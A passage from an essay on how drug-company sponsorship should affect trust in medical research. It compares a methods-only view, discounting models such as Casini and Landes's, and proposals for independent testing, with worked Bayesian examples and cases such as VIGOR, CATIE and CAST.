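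The New Republic also describes an experiment in which Aaron Kesselheim gave doctors descriptions of trials of fictitious drugs. The descriptions were identical except that some said industry had funded the trial. Doctors rated those trials as less rigorous, which was a mistake because the methods were the same. Having less confidence in the results would not necessarily have been a mistake, since doctors can't tell from a description of one trial whether the company ran others and didn't report them.

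Rosenbaum's point about disgust is weaker than it looks, because people can be disgusted by a real problem. It is also an argument about her opponents' motives, the kind of argument Rothman had objected to. KevinMD's *Has criticism of the pharmaceutical industry gone too far?* (2015) reports that the journal asked whether self-righteous "pharmascolds" were blocking useful collaboration. Mad in America's *Critical responses mount as influential medical journal downplays conflicts of interest* (2015) reports a post by one critic, who replied that the label was itself an ad hominem attack.

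Steinbrook, Kassirer and Angell (2015), three former senior editors of the journal, answered Rosenbaum in the *British Medical Journal* with *Justifying conflicts of interest in medical journals*. They agreed that collaboration between universities and companies can speed up medical progress, but thought it could flourish with far less money. US companies had reported paying doctors and teaching hospitals nearly $3.7 billion in the last five months of 2013. The editors approved of research support and of genuine consulting on specific projects, but saw no excuse for gifts, meals or travel. They also asked for evidence that critics had silenced anyone, and said Rosenbaum had offered none.

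Rosenbaum and the journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, had defended doctors against the charge that companies had bought them. Steinbrook and colleagues replied that nobody needed to make that charge. For their main argument, they quoted the ethicist Dennis Thompson, who wrote in 1993 that conflict-of-interest rules assume only that outsiders often cannot tell which researchers let money sway them, not that most do. For the same reason, judges step down from cases in which they have a financial stake.

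In 1990 the journal barred authors with a financial interest in a company or its competitors from writing editorials or reviews about their products. It still accepted research papers from such authors if they disclosed their ties. It treated editorials and reviews differently because they contain no primary data and depend on the author's judgement in choosing and interpreting other people's work. They are a hard case for the methods-only view, because they have few methods to examine. Kassirer and Angell, who enforced the rule as editors, found that they could nearly always get excellent authors without a conflict. That counts against Rosenbaum's worry that such rules replace experts with people whose main asset is their independence, at least for a journal that most experts would be glad to write for.

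### Reutlinger's account of what is wrong with biased research

The philosopher Alexander Reutlinger offers a more precise reason to look past the sponsor. In *What is epistemically wrong with research affected by sponsorship bias?* (2020), he argues that such research is flawed as a source of knowledge if and only if the researchers make false claims about how far their data support the hypothesis.

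His main example is bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics and food cans that acts like oestrogen. He relies on a 2005 survey by vom Saal and Hughes, who found that 90% of publicly funded low-dose studies reported significant effects and that no industry-funded study did. Industry-funded researchers had used a strain of rat, the CD-SD, that hardly responds to such chemicals. Two of their studies included a positive control, a substance already known to have the effect, to check that the experiment could detect it. The control was DES, a synthetic oestrogen known to cause cancer, and it had no effect on the rats either. The published articles did not mention it, and later industry-funded studies left out the positive control.

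Let H be the hypothesis that low doses do not cause cancer, E the finding of no effect, and K the knowledge that the rats are insensitive. If K makes E certain, then

P(H | E and K) = P(H | K)

The finding has a Bayes factor of 1, or close to 1 if the rats are only very probably insensitive. Reutlinger reaches the same conclusion with the philosopher Deborah Mayo's non-Bayesian test. On that test, data support a hypothesis only if the experiment would very probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it were false, which this experiment could not have done.

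The fault therefore lies in the claim that the experiment was evidence of safety, not in the rats or the sponsor's interest. A scientist could properly use the same rats to study why the strain resists oestrogens. Some publicly funded laboratories also used CD-SD rats at first, and if they had concluded that bisphenol A was safe, they would have been wrong for the same reason. The sponsor's interest may explain why someone made a false claim, but a critic can show that the claim is false without knowing who paid for the study or what anyone intended.

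Daniel Steel, another philosopher, objects that researchers can mislead with true statements. In a company-funded trial of paroxetine in adolescents, 11 of 93 patients on the drug had serious adverse effects, compared with 2 on placebo, and the article called the drug "generally well tolerated". One could defend this as true because most patients had none. Reutlinger replies that doctors would naturally take the phrase to mean that such effects were rare and little more common than on placebo, in which case it is false. That is a fair answer for a vague phrase, but it is less convincing for the inverted heart-attack ratio in the VIGOR article, which was arithmetically correct and still made the result look harmless.

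Reutlinger explains what the fault is, but a reader may not be able to find it. He also discusses a year-long trial of Celebrex, a rival of Vioxx, that Celebrex's maker sponsored. The published article reported fewer side effects than with older drugs, but it used only the first six months of data. Over the full year, the advantage disappeared. The claim was already false when the article appeared, yet the expert who wrote a favourable editorial about it in *JAMA* did not know this and was furious when he found out.

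Reutlinger judges such cases by a principle of complete local evidence, which requires researchers to consider all the data from the study. He allows that this should "perhaps" extend to a series of studies on the same subject. The extension matters because, without it, a company that reports one trial accurately and hides four others has made no false claim about the data in question.

### Sterne and Bero on the Cochrane tool

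In 2013 the same disagreement came up over whether Cochrane should make funding a standard item in its risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials. Cochrane is an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical treatments. Reviewers using the tool described what had happened in a trial under six headings and rated each one as low, unclear or high risk. They could also use an optional heading for other biases. Cochrane let reviewers consider sponsorship there in its 2008 handbook, but told them not to in the 2011 edition.

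Sterne, a medical statistician, argued at a Cochrane meeting in Quebec against rating trials as being at high risk of bias because of conflicts of interest. He called conflict of interest in medical research a huge problem, but thought it arose mainly through unreported outcomes, unpublished trials and the choice of comparator, none of which makes a trial's published result wrong. In the case of Tamiflu, the influenza drug, he saw little sense in rating the published trials as high risk when the bias lay in the meta-analysis, which almost certainly omitted the negative ones. Likewise, if a trial reports pain relief properly but leaves out a side effect, the pain result is still sound, but the analysis of the side effect is biased.

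Sterne treated comparators in the same way. A trial may be accurate but unhelpful if it tests a drug against a badly chosen alternative. He cited a 2006 meta-analysis by Kearney and colleagues, in which COX-2 inhibitors and high doses of ibuprofen and diclofenac moderately raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but high-dose naproxen did not. A faultless trial of the COX-2 inhibitor Vioxx against diclofenac might therefore have made the drug look safe for the heart. Sterne proposed comparing all the candidate drugs in a network meta-analysis, which combines direct comparisons with indirect ones made through a shared comparator.

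Sterne said that the existing tool handled selective reporting badly, with reviewers often writing "unclear" and giving unreliable ratings. He wanted a new tool, applied to the whole meta-analysis, with guidance on using protocols, trial registries and regulators' files. He also wanted every Cochrane review to display and discuss conflicts of interest. If most of the evidence came from one company, he thought reviewers should search harder for missing results and look closely at the comparators, but should not count the sponsorship itself against a trial.

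Lisa Bero, who had studied how the tobacco industry influenced research, argued that the tool should include funding as an item. She held that funding fitted the definition of bias, that empirical evidence linked it to bias, and that the existing items did not capture this. She answered the worry about overlap with other items by saying that risks of bias need not be mutually exclusive. She also pointed out that funding can bias a whole field when companies have paid for every study in it, which leaves reviewers with no independent trials for comparison.

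Her first reason is the least convincing, since funding can cause errors but is not itself an error. She also attributed to her opponents the belief that reviewers can identify and perfectly measure every mechanism of bias, which Sterne did not hold. Her third reason is the important one. If sponsors affect results in ways that a published report does not reveal, reviewers who rate only the report will miss them. Researchers disagree about whether the funding effect persists among trials of equal quality, which is an empirical question.

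But a funding item would be imprecise. In *Uncovering Hidden Bias in Clinical Research*, an interview with Issues in Science and Technology, Bero said that comparing whole bodies of research can reveal a bias towards industry without showing how it arose. A reviewer who marked every company trial "high risk" would not know which of them were distorted, or by how much. If companies had paid for all the trials, every trial would get the same rating. Sterne's proposal would give reviewers something specific to look for, if they could get the documents.

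### What a reader would have to be able to see

The methods-only view is correct if every route from the sponsor's interest to the result passes through something the reader can observe. Write R for a favourable report, M for everything she knows about how the study was done and reported, and S for the fact that an interested company paid. The condition is

P(R | H, M, S) = P(R | H, M)

and the same when H is false. The Bayes factor then depends only on M, and a reader who also discounts for the sponsor counts the same fault twice.

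Suppose an effective drug gets a favourable report with probability 0.80 whatever the comparator. A useless drug gets one with probability 0.05 against a fair comparator and 0.25 against a weak one, and sponsors choose the weak one 60% of the time. A reader who knows only that a company paid for the study should assume a false-positive rate of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17, which gives a favourable report a Bayes factor of about 4.7. Once she reads the article and learns which comparator was used, she can ignore who paid and use a Bayes factor of 16 if the comparator was fair or 3.2 if it was weak.

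The sponsor's name also matters if the company may have run five such trials and published only a favourable one. If it did, the right factor for a fair comparator is about 4.4, as in the earlier example, but she cannot tell from the article whether to use 4.4 or 16. If companies with a stake in the result are more likely than others to leave trials unpublished, the sponsor's name is evidence about which figure is closer.

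How well the view works therefore depends on which documents the reader has. Mukherjee and colleagues, who used the FDA's files on VIGOR, had much less need to consider Merck's interests than a doctor who had only the journal article.

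## The view that the sponsor should change how much a study counts

A reader who has only the published article cannot check most of what a sponsor might have done. Supporters of the discounting view say the sponsor's interest should therefore affect how much weight she gives the study. They disagree about how large the adjustment should be, and even about whether it should always be downward.

### Proposals for a general discount

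In 2008 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis argued that newly discovered effects tend to be exaggerated, and suggested a "rational down-adjustment of effect sizes". *Meta-Research Evidence for Evaluating Therapies* (Fuller 2018) cites two surveys of how often early results are exaggerated. In the first, Ioannidis looked at highly cited studies that had found a treatment to work and that he could compare with a second study. The second study contradicted the first, or found a much smaller effect, in 41% of cases. The other survey covered the whole Cochrane database and found that when a first trial reported a very large effect, later meta-analyses substantially reduced the estimate 90% of the time.

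Much of this exaggeration would occur without any sponsor. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 1 point, and a small trial measures the effect with a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 1 point. The result will be statistically significant only if the trial measures an effect of about 2 points or more. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be about double the true effect or more. Ioannidis counted conflicts of interest as another of several causes. His surveys are a reason to be cautious about any early or dramatic result, but giving sponsored studies less weight than others requires separate evidence.

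The philosopher Jacob Stegenga went further in *Medical Nihilism* (2018), where he argued that we should have low confidence in medical interventions on average. He relies on Bayes's rule:

P(works | favourable evidence) = P(works) × P(favourable evidence | works) ÷ P(favourable evidence)

If flexible methods and interested sponsors produce favourable evidence for most drugs, the last term is large whether or not a given drug works, and the evidence does little to raise the probability that the drug works. The argument is valid, but an average over all of medicine, which includes both insulin and reboxetine, is a poor guide to a particular drug.

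### When an interest undermines trust

Discounting studies more selectively requires an account of which interests matter. Wilholt (2009), in *Bias and values in scientific research*, argues that nobody can remove all preferences from science. Researchers have to accept some mixture of false positives and false negatives, and the data alone do not determine which mixture is right. Someone worried about missing a danger will want a more sensitive test than someone worried about banning a safe product. Scientific communities settle this by convention, for instance with the 5% threshold for significance, so that scientists can rely on each other's results without knowing each other's preferences. On Wilholt's account, a sponsor biases research when it breaks these conventions to make its preferred result more likely.

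This explains why bias damages trust as well as accuracy, but it depends on the conventions being good. VIGOR's lead author said that journals did not normally print cut-off dates. If so, the article broke no convention by leaving one out, but readers still needed the date.

Elliott (2013), in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility*, asks whether readers could judge research without knowing who sponsored it. He examines ten criteria that Conrad and Becker drew up in 2011 for assessing research regardless of who paid for it. They include peer review, prior registration, public release of the data and a guarantee that the lead investigator controls the study. Elliott finds that only one, a clear objective with a suitable design, bears directly on whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Most of the others are steps that may discourage bias or make it easier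 to detect, and there is little evidence on how well they indicate credibility. It would be odd to rely on these and exclude funding, for which there is at least some evidence.

Conrad and Becker thought that considering who funded a study was contrary to the spirit of science. Elliott replies that scientists routinely correct for known errors in their instruments and should do the same for their own known biases. However, he doesn't want readers to suspect all research that companies pay for. He proposes that the danger is greatest when findings are ambiguous or hard to establish and a person or institution has both a strong incentive and the opportunity to influence them in ways that damage their credibility.

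A company testing a new transistor or battery has little reason to fool itself, because customers will notice if the product fails. It has more reason to fool itself when it studies a subtle health risk that customers could never trace back to the product. A government agency can be in the same position, for example when the US Department of Energy pays for research on whether its own facilities dispose of nuclear waste safely. *Taking Financial Relationships into Account When Assessing Research* (Resnik and Elliott, 2013) lists at least five factors to consider, including whether the funder has a history of influencing research.

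These conditions imply that the discount can differ between two results from the same trial. Patients can tell whether a painkiller relieves their pain, so Merck could not have gained much for long by exaggerating how well Vioxx relieved it. But a patient who has a heart attack cannot tell whether the drug caused it. A reader of VIGOR therefore had more reason to discount the reassurance about heart attacks than the finding that the two drugs relieved arthritis about equally well.

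### Evidence about evidence

Fuller gives a general argument for discounting sponsored trials. A trial is first-order evidence about a drug. A survey showing that sponsored trials report favourable results more often is evidence about the trial, which he calls meta-evidence. He imagines a doctor who reads a company's favourable trial and becomes confident that the drug works. She then learns of a survey in which company trials were 1.32 times as likely as others to report that the product worked. Fuller thinks she should become less confident, even though nothing in the trial report has changed.

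Let H be the hypothesis that the drug works, and E the claim that the trial produced a favourable result without bias. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Suppose the doctor would give H a probability of 0.80 if the result were sound, and would go back to her prior of 0.20 if it were not. If she is 95% sure that the result is sound, her probability for H is 0.77. If the survey lowers that 95% to 70%, her probability for H falls to 0.62, although she would still give H a probability of 0.80 if she knew the result was sound.

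Fuller uses this to answer the objection that only the trial itself, not a survey of other trials, can show that a drug causes an improvement. A second objection is that the doctor should look for bias in the trial itself instead of relying on the class it belongs to. He agrees that she should when she can, but says that sponsors' influence is often too subtle to find in a single report. The methods-only view works roughly when she can find the bias in the trial itself.

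He has more trouble with the objection that the survey's findings have several possible explanations. He replies that every plausible one either lowers confidence in a sponsored trial or leaves it unchanged, so on balance confidence should fall. But some explanations would raise it. A company that can afford large trials may detect real effects more often, and one that drops unpromising drugs early will have better drugs left to test.

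Even if the adjustment should be downward, the doctor still has to decide how large to make it. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised survey of economists and the American public. A conflict of interest reduced trust in an economics paper's findings by 28% on average, with large differences between kinds of conflict. This may not be the right amount. Elliott cites psychological research in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict had great difficulty judging how much to discount the advice.

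### Casini and Landes's model

In *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence* (2024), Lorenzo Casini and Jürgen Landes object to discounting all sponsored trials uniformly. They argue that if sponsored trials are often designed as well as others or better, it is unjust to mark down a well-run trial merely because it is sponsored. This is a good objection to proposals to lower a study's quality score because of its funding. It is less fair to Fuller, who would let a reader's knowledge of a particular trial override the survey.

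Casini and Landes don't conclude that readers should ignore the sponsor. They appeal to the principle of total evidence, which tells a reader to use everything she knows, including what she knows about the source. Their model has six variables, each with two possible values:

| Variable | What it represents | Probabilities the model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Whether the drug has a clinically significant benefit | 0.001 to 0.01 that it does |
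| Conflict of interest | Whether the study has one | At least 0.7 |
| For-profit funding | A visible sign of a conflict | 0.9 with a conflict, 0.1 without |
| Quality | Whether the study is of high quality | 0.5 to 0.9 with a conflict, 0.5 without |
| Quality score | A visible sign of quality | A high score has probability 0.9 if quality is high, 0.3 to 0.7 if it is low |
| Report | Whether the study reports a significant benefit | Depends on the hypothesis, the conflict and the quality |

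The reader sees the funding, the quality score and the report, and infers the rest from them. She can't learn much from the score. If half of unsponsored studies are high-quality, a high score raises the probability that a particular unsponsored study is high-quality from 0.5 to between 0.56 and 0.75.

A conflict of interest affects the report along two paths. The first runs through the study's quality, which the conflict raises because a company can pay for larger samples and better designs. A high-quality study is more likely to give a favourable report if the drug works and less likely if it doesn't. The second path runs directly from the conflict to the report, through influences that a quality score would not capture, such as ghostwriting or unreported outcomes. These make a favourable report more likely whether or not the drug works.

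A sponsored study supports the hypothesis more than an unsponsored one if its Bayes factor is larger:

P(favourable | works, sponsored) ÷ P(favourable | does not work, sponsored) > P(favourable | works, unsponsored) ÷ P(favourable | does not work, unsponsored)

(The paper's sentence introducing this theorem has an inequality reversed, but the formula is right.) Sponsorship can therefore strengthen a favourable report if it raises the true-positive rate by a larger proportion than the false-positive rate.

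### A worked example

Suppose half of unsponsored studies are of high quality. If the drug works, a high-quality unsponsored study gives a favourable report with probability 0.80 and a low-quality one with probability 0.55. If it doesn't, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.15. A reader who doesn't know the quality of a particular study should average over the two kinds:

- If the drug works: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.675
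- If it does not: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.10

The Bayes factor is 0.675 ÷ 0.10 = 6.75.

Now suppose 90% of sponsored studies are of high quality, but the sponsor also makes favourable reports more likely at each level of quality. If the drug works, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.65. If it doesn't, they are 0.10 and 0.30:

- If the drug works: 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.875
- If it does not: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.12

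The factor is about 7.3, slightly higher than for an unsponsored study, because the gain in quality more than makes up for the sponsor's doubling of the false-positive rate at each level of quality. But if the sponsor's direct influence is stronger, so that a high-quality sponsored study of a useless drug gives a favourable report with probability 0.20 instead of 0.10, the factor drops to about 4.2.

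Casini and Landes use surveys to decide which case is more realistic. From these, they take it that a conflict of interest makes favourable reports between 1.3 and 4 times as frequent. With a prior of 0.01, the three kinds of study compare as follows:

| Study | Favourable if the drug works | Favourable if it does not | Bayes factor | Frequency of favourable reports compared with unsponsored studies |
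|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsponsored | 0.675 | 0.10 | 6.75 | 1 |
| Sponsored, weaker direct influence | 0.875 | 0.12 | 7.3 | 1.2 |
| Sponsored, stronger direct influence | 0.875 | 0.21 | 4.2 | 2.05 |

Only the case with the stronger influence falls within their range, so on these numbers the reader should discount a sponsored study.

The comparison changes once the reader knows a study's quality. With the weaker influence, a high-quality study has a factor of 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9 if it is sponsored and 16 if it is not. For low-quality studies, the factors are about 2.2 and 3.7. The unsponsored study is better evidence at each level of quality, and sponsored studies do better overall only because more of them are of high quality. A reader who has already taken a sponsored trial's good design into account should still discount it for the sponsor. But she should prefer it to a low-quality unsponsored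 one, since even with the stronger influence its factor is 4.5, compared with 3.7 for the unsponsored trial.

In the same example, sponsorship makes an unfavourable report more informative. With the stronger influence, a sponsored study gives an unfavourable report with probability 0.79 if the drug is useless and 0.125 if it works, a ratio of 6.3 in favour of the drug being useless. For an unsponsored study, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0.325, a ratio of 2.8. A company has no motive to invent bad news about its own product, which is one reason APPROVe was so damaging to Vioxx.

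### How far the model can be trusted

The model's conclusion depends heavily on its low prior. At a prior of 0.01, about 94 of every 100 favourable unsponsored reports in the example are false. If sponsored studies produce twice as many favourable reports, nearly all the extra ones must be false positives. Sponsored studies could be stronger evidence only if they detected more than twice as many of the drugs that work, which is impossible unless independent studies miss more than half of them.

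Casini and Landes calculate that higher quality alone could make favourable reports at most 1.8 times as frequent. This limit is too high, because better studies of useless drugs produce fewer favourable reports, and the low prior they assume implies that almost all the drugs are useless. If sponsorship in the example raised the share of high-quality studies to 90% and did nothing else, favourable reports would be about 0.63 times as frequent. If their prior is right, their case for a direct influence is therefore stronger than they claim.

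But the prior is probably too low for many trials. A drug in a large late-stage trial has already passed earlier tests, so its chance of working should be well above 1 in 100. With a prior of 0.5, the weaker influence makes favourable reports 1.28 times as frequent, which is hard to distinguish from the bottom of the range. A reader with that prior could accept the survey figure of about 1.3 and still give sponsored studies slightly more weight than others.

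The top of the range, 4, is also wrong. It comes from a 2003 review by Joel Lexchin and colleagues, who reported it as an odds ratio, but Casini and Landes use it as a ratio of probabilities. The two can differ greatly when the outcome is common. Elliott cites a comparison of studies of four industrial chemicals in which 37 of 43 industry-funded studies (86%) found no evidence of harm, compared with 47 of 118 others (40%). The ratio of probabilities is about 2.2, but the odds ratio is 9.3.

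If half of independent trials are favourable, an odds ratio of 4 means that 80% of sponsored trials are, only 1.6 times the independent rate. In the worked example, where about 11% of unsponsored studies are favourable, the same odds ratio makes the sponsored rate about 3.0 times as high. The stronger influence, at 2.05, would be within the limit of 3.0 but above the limit of 1.6. Correcting the mistake doesn't remove the evidence of a funding effect, but it narrows the range in which a large discount would be justified.

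A more serious gap is that the model does not link sponsorship to whether the drug works. Companies choose which drugs to test. Suppose sponsored and unsponsored trials are equally good, with a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, but 30% of the drugs in sponsored trials work, compared with 20% of those in unsponsored trials. Then 27.5% of sponsored trials and 20% of unsponsored ones will be favourable, a ratio of about 1.4. This selection produces a funding effect within the authors' range without any bias. After a favourable report, the probability that the drug works is 0.87 if the trial was sponsored and 0.80 if it was not, so a reader would be wrong to discount the sponsored trial.

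Researchers can separate selection from bias by looking at trials in which rival companies compare the same two drugs. If each company's trials favour its own drug, selection cannot be the whole explanation, because the two drugs cannot each be better than the other.

The model also covers only one study at a time. A reader with two independent favourable reports, each with a factor of 4.2, can multiply the factors to get about 17. If one company paid for both studies and influenced them in the same way, the second report adds much less evidence. And the model includes only whether a study reported a significant benefit, whereas doctors need to know how large the benefit is. Casini and Landes acknowledge both limits.

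### Discounts in a meta-analysis

Statisticians have built models that combine several studies and estimate the size of an effect. *Synthesizing cross-design evidence and cross-format data using network meta-regression* (2022) applies one to trials of antidepressants. For trials that compared two active drugs, the researchers assumed that any bias would favour the sponsored drug, and they estimated the average bias from the data. They found that trials overestimated the effects of sponsored drugs on average. Trials with a moderate risk of bias gave much the same estimates of the drugs' benefit over placebo as trials with a low risk. In this case, knowing who sponsored a trial gave the researchers information about bias that a standard check of its methods did not.

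But the adjustment explained little of the disagreement between trials. A measure of variation in the drugs' effects between trials fell from 0.210 to 0.176 in one version of the model, with wide uncertainty, and was 0.213 in another.

Casini and Landes have since worked with two statisticians on a similar method, described in *A robust Bayesian model to quantify and adjust for study quality* (Troffaes, Casini and colleagues, 2025). Their model widens the uncertainty around a low-quality study and adds a bias term for a study with a conflict of interest. This makes sense because carelessness can push a result in either direction, whereas a sponsor's interest usually pushes it in one direction. Since nobody knows the exact probabilities, the researchers use ranges and check whether the conclusion holds across each range.

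Sterne and Bero disagreed about a funding item at Cochrane in 2013. Cochrane is now developing a separate tool, TACIT, for conflicts of interest in randomised trials.

### Inferring bad news from silence

A reader can also learn something when a sponsor reports nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, an interested party cannot gain by hiding bad news. Suppose a product has a quality grade from 1 to 10, with each grade equally likely, and the seller can prove the grade or stay silent but cannot lie. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would assume the average grade, 5.5. Sellers with grades of 6 or more would therefore reveal them. Buyers would then realise that a silent seller had a grade between 1 and 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would reveal theirs too. This continues until only sellers with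 a grade of 1 have nothing to gain by revealing it, and buyers correctly assume that a silent seller has the lowest grade.

On this argument, readers must assume that a company would publish a favourable result if it had one, but not that the company is honest. They must also know that it ran a trial. Suppose a company publishes a trial only if the result is favourable, which has probability 0.80 if the drug works and 0.05 if it doesn't. If a reader knows that the company ran a trial, silence has a Bayes factor of 0.20 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, and lowers her probability that the drug works from 0.20 to 0.05. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it ran one, the factor is 0.62 and her probability falls to 0.13. At a 10% chance, the factor is 0.92 and her probability falls only to 0.19.

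The two antidepressants discussed earlier show the difference. The German institute that assessed reboxetine knew how many trials Pfizer had run, so it could treat the missing data as a reason not to endorse the drug. Readers of the one published paroxetine trial in young people had no reason to think that the trial's sponsor was withholding anything.

An omission is also less informative when there are innocent reasons for it, such as a general habit of leaving out cut-off dates. Some readers also don't draw an inference from an omission even when they could. For example, the digest for family doctors drew none from VIGOR's missing heart attack counts.

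Grossman and Milgrom's result also requires that whatever the seller reveals is accurate. The VIGOR article reported a heart attack rate of 0.4% for rofecoxib, but the rate would have been 0.5% with the three missing cases.

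## The view that sponsors should not run the tests

A reader who discounts a study trusts it less but still lacks the information it left out. A doctor who discounted the VIGOR article still would not have known about the three missing heart attacks or how rofecoxib compared with a placebo. If a drug's maker paid for every trial of it and she discounts them all heavily, her view of the drug stays close to what it was before the trials, and she is no better able to decide whether to prescribe it. Supporters of independent testing therefore want to change who runs the trials. *Exploring the Asymmetrical Relationship Between the Power of Finance Bias and Evidence* (Howick, 2019) quotes John Ioannidis, who thinks nobody should ask companies to assess their own products. If companies have to do so, he says, he cannot blame them for buying the best advertisement.

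### Proposals and working examples

Marcia Angell, one of the three editors who answered Rosenbaum, set out the best-known proposal in her book *The Truth About the Drug Companies* (2004). She wanted an institute for prescription drug trials within the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Companies would pay a share of their revenue into it, but no payment would be tied to a particular drug. They would still discover and sell drugs, but university researchers under contract to the institute would design the trials, analyse the data and publish the results.

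The philosopher James Robert Brown went further in *Politics, Method, and Medical Research* (2008), arguing for abolishing medical patents and paying for the research with public money. Angell's plan takes testing away from companies, and Brown's would also remove much of what they stand to gain from a good result. Governments would have to pay for discovering drugs as well as testing them. The philosopher Julian Reiss criticised Brown's plan in *In Favour of a Millian Proposal to Reform Biomedical Research* (2010) and sketched an alternative that drew on John Stuart Mill, who had defended temporary patents.

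Italy has had a modest version of Angell's levy since 2005. Companies pay a fund 5% of what they spend on promoting drugs to doctors, and the national medicines agency uses part of the money for independent research, including studies that no company has a commercial reason to run.

Governments also pay for single trials that compare rival products. Howick describes how company-funded comparisons of antipsychotic drugs had contradicted one another. Olanzapine beat risperidone, risperidone beat quetiapine, and quetiapine beat olanzapine, with the winner depending on the sponsor. The US National Institute of Mental Health paid for a trial called CATIE, in which 1,493 people with schizophrenia took one of four newer drugs or perphenazine, a cheap drug from the 1950s. Lieberman and colleagues reported in 2005 that about three-quarters of the patients stopped their assigned drug within 18 months.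 Patients stayed on olanzapine longest but also gained the most weight on it, and perphenazine did about as well as the other newer drugs. A company with a new drug to sell had little reason to pay for a comparison with perphenazine. CATIE was not fully independent of the manufacturers, since they supplied the drugs and several investigators had received money from them.

### One source that never changes its reports

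*The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents* (Holman and Bruner, 2015) models how a single biased source affects a community of honest researchers. It extends a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman in which each researcher can use one of two treatments. In every round, she uses the one she thinks is better, counts the successes, and updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. Holman and Bruner added an agent whose reports favour one treatment whether or not it is better. With this agent present, the community never converges on the truth.

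A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose everyone knows that the old treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new drug really cures 45%. Nine honest researchers pool all the reports they receive. So far 450 of 1,000 patients on the new drug have recovered, so they abandon it. The biased agent keeps reporting 60 recoveries per 100 patients. After six rounds the pooled record is 810 recoveries among 1,600 patients, just over 50%, and the honest researchers go back to the drug. They treat 900 patients and cure 405, which brings the pooled rate down to 49% even with another biased report. They abandon the drug again, and three more biased reports bring them back. The cycle repeats because honest researchers stop collecting evidence on a treatment once they think it is worse, while the biased agent keeps reporting on it.

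The learners can recover if they choose whom to trust. Holman and Bruner let them form the network themselves, so they can stop listening to a source whose reports keep conflicting with their own experience. In the example, only about one in 500 honest trials of 100 patients would show 60 or more recoveries, so a colleague who reports 60 every time soon stands out. A more careful colleague who reports 52 is much harder to catch, because about one in ten honest trials would show at least that many.

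This remedy is a kind of discounting, but it depends on independent tests, because the honest researchers can identify the biased agent only by comparing its reports with their own results. The remedy would not help in the fields that worried Bero, where companies have paid for every study.

### Bias without a biased researcher

A company can also mislead a field in which everyone is honest. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) gives the example of drugs that doctors prescribed in the 1980s to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed that suppressing these beats might prevent sudden death, warned that the drugs could also make the irregularity worse. His group judged drugs by whether patients survived, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle counted irregular beats, which took days or weeks rather than years.

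Companies funded Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept to the quicker method published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels, and their method became standard even among people without company money. Eventually the NIH paid for a trial that counted deaths, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). In 1989 its investigators reported that 7.7% of patients taking either of two of the drugs had died, compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo.

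Holman and Bruner say that Morganroth held the same views before and after he worked with industry, and they compare his methods in 1978 and 1986. But Howick reports that Morganroth had industry ties from at least 1976. If so, the 1978 paper does not show what he thought before he worked with industry. Holman and Bruner's model avoids this problem because its researchers cannot be corrupted.

The model again has two treatments, with true success rates of 50% and 45%, and 20 researchers. Each has her own method of measuring success, so the worse treatment may look better to some of them. They also differ in how many trials they can run per round, from 50 to 100. Now and then one leaves, and a newcomer j learns a method from one of the others. The chance that she learns it from researcher k is

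P(j learns k's method) = k's trials per round ÷ total trials per round of everyone except j

A company then funds extra trials for any researcher whose method makes its drug, the worse treatment, look good enough. In one set of simulations, researchers qualified if their method put the drug's success rate above 48%. The funding doesn't change anyone's method or reasoning, but it spreads favourable results, and more newcomers learn the methods that produce them. If 5 of the 20 researchers qualify and everyone starts with 75 trials, giving those five 100 extra trials each raises the share of newcomers they train from 25% to about 44%.

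Holman and Bruner found that company funding made the research community less likely to settle on the better treatment, and that more funding reduced the likelihood further. Funding had no such effect when all the researchers used the same method, because the company had nobody to select.

Public money did not always help in the simulations. When a public agency funded everyone who ran at least 75 trials per round, it made the community less reliable. A researcher who could run only 60 trials on her own qualified if the company paid for 20 more, so the agency added to the company's influence. The community did significantly better when the agency ignored company-funded trials when choosing whom to fund. That rule would be awkward in practice, because an applicant's best work may be company-funded. The simulations are also weak evidence of how large the effect is in real fields, where researchers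 argue about methods and can test one against another. Many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in CAST.

### Howick on evidence and power

Howick argues that reformers have relied too heavily on better standards of evidence. After thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness, maimed more than 10,000 babies, the US Congress passed a law in 1962 that required controlled studies before a drug could be approved. The law did not settle what the studies had to measure. In 1980 the makers of heart-rhythm drugs convened a conference on that question. Morganroth chaired it, and the agenda excluded whether suppressing irregular beats prevented sudden death. Robert Temple of the FDA said he was troubled by treating a reduction in irregular beats as effectiveness, but Morganroth set the objection aside. A senior FDA official then told the meeting that the agency sometimes accepted such measures,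 including for these drugs. The companies had the money and organisation to shape how regulators applied the stricter rules.

Higher standards can help the sponsor because they make trials more expensive. Researchers could once run a randomised trial without outside money, but late-stage trials now cost so much that universities depend on company funding, and fewer people are left to check the companies' work. Howick concludes that medicine needs at least independent evaluation, and also ways to make keeping patients healthy profitable, such as bonds that pay investors only if a health programme saves money.

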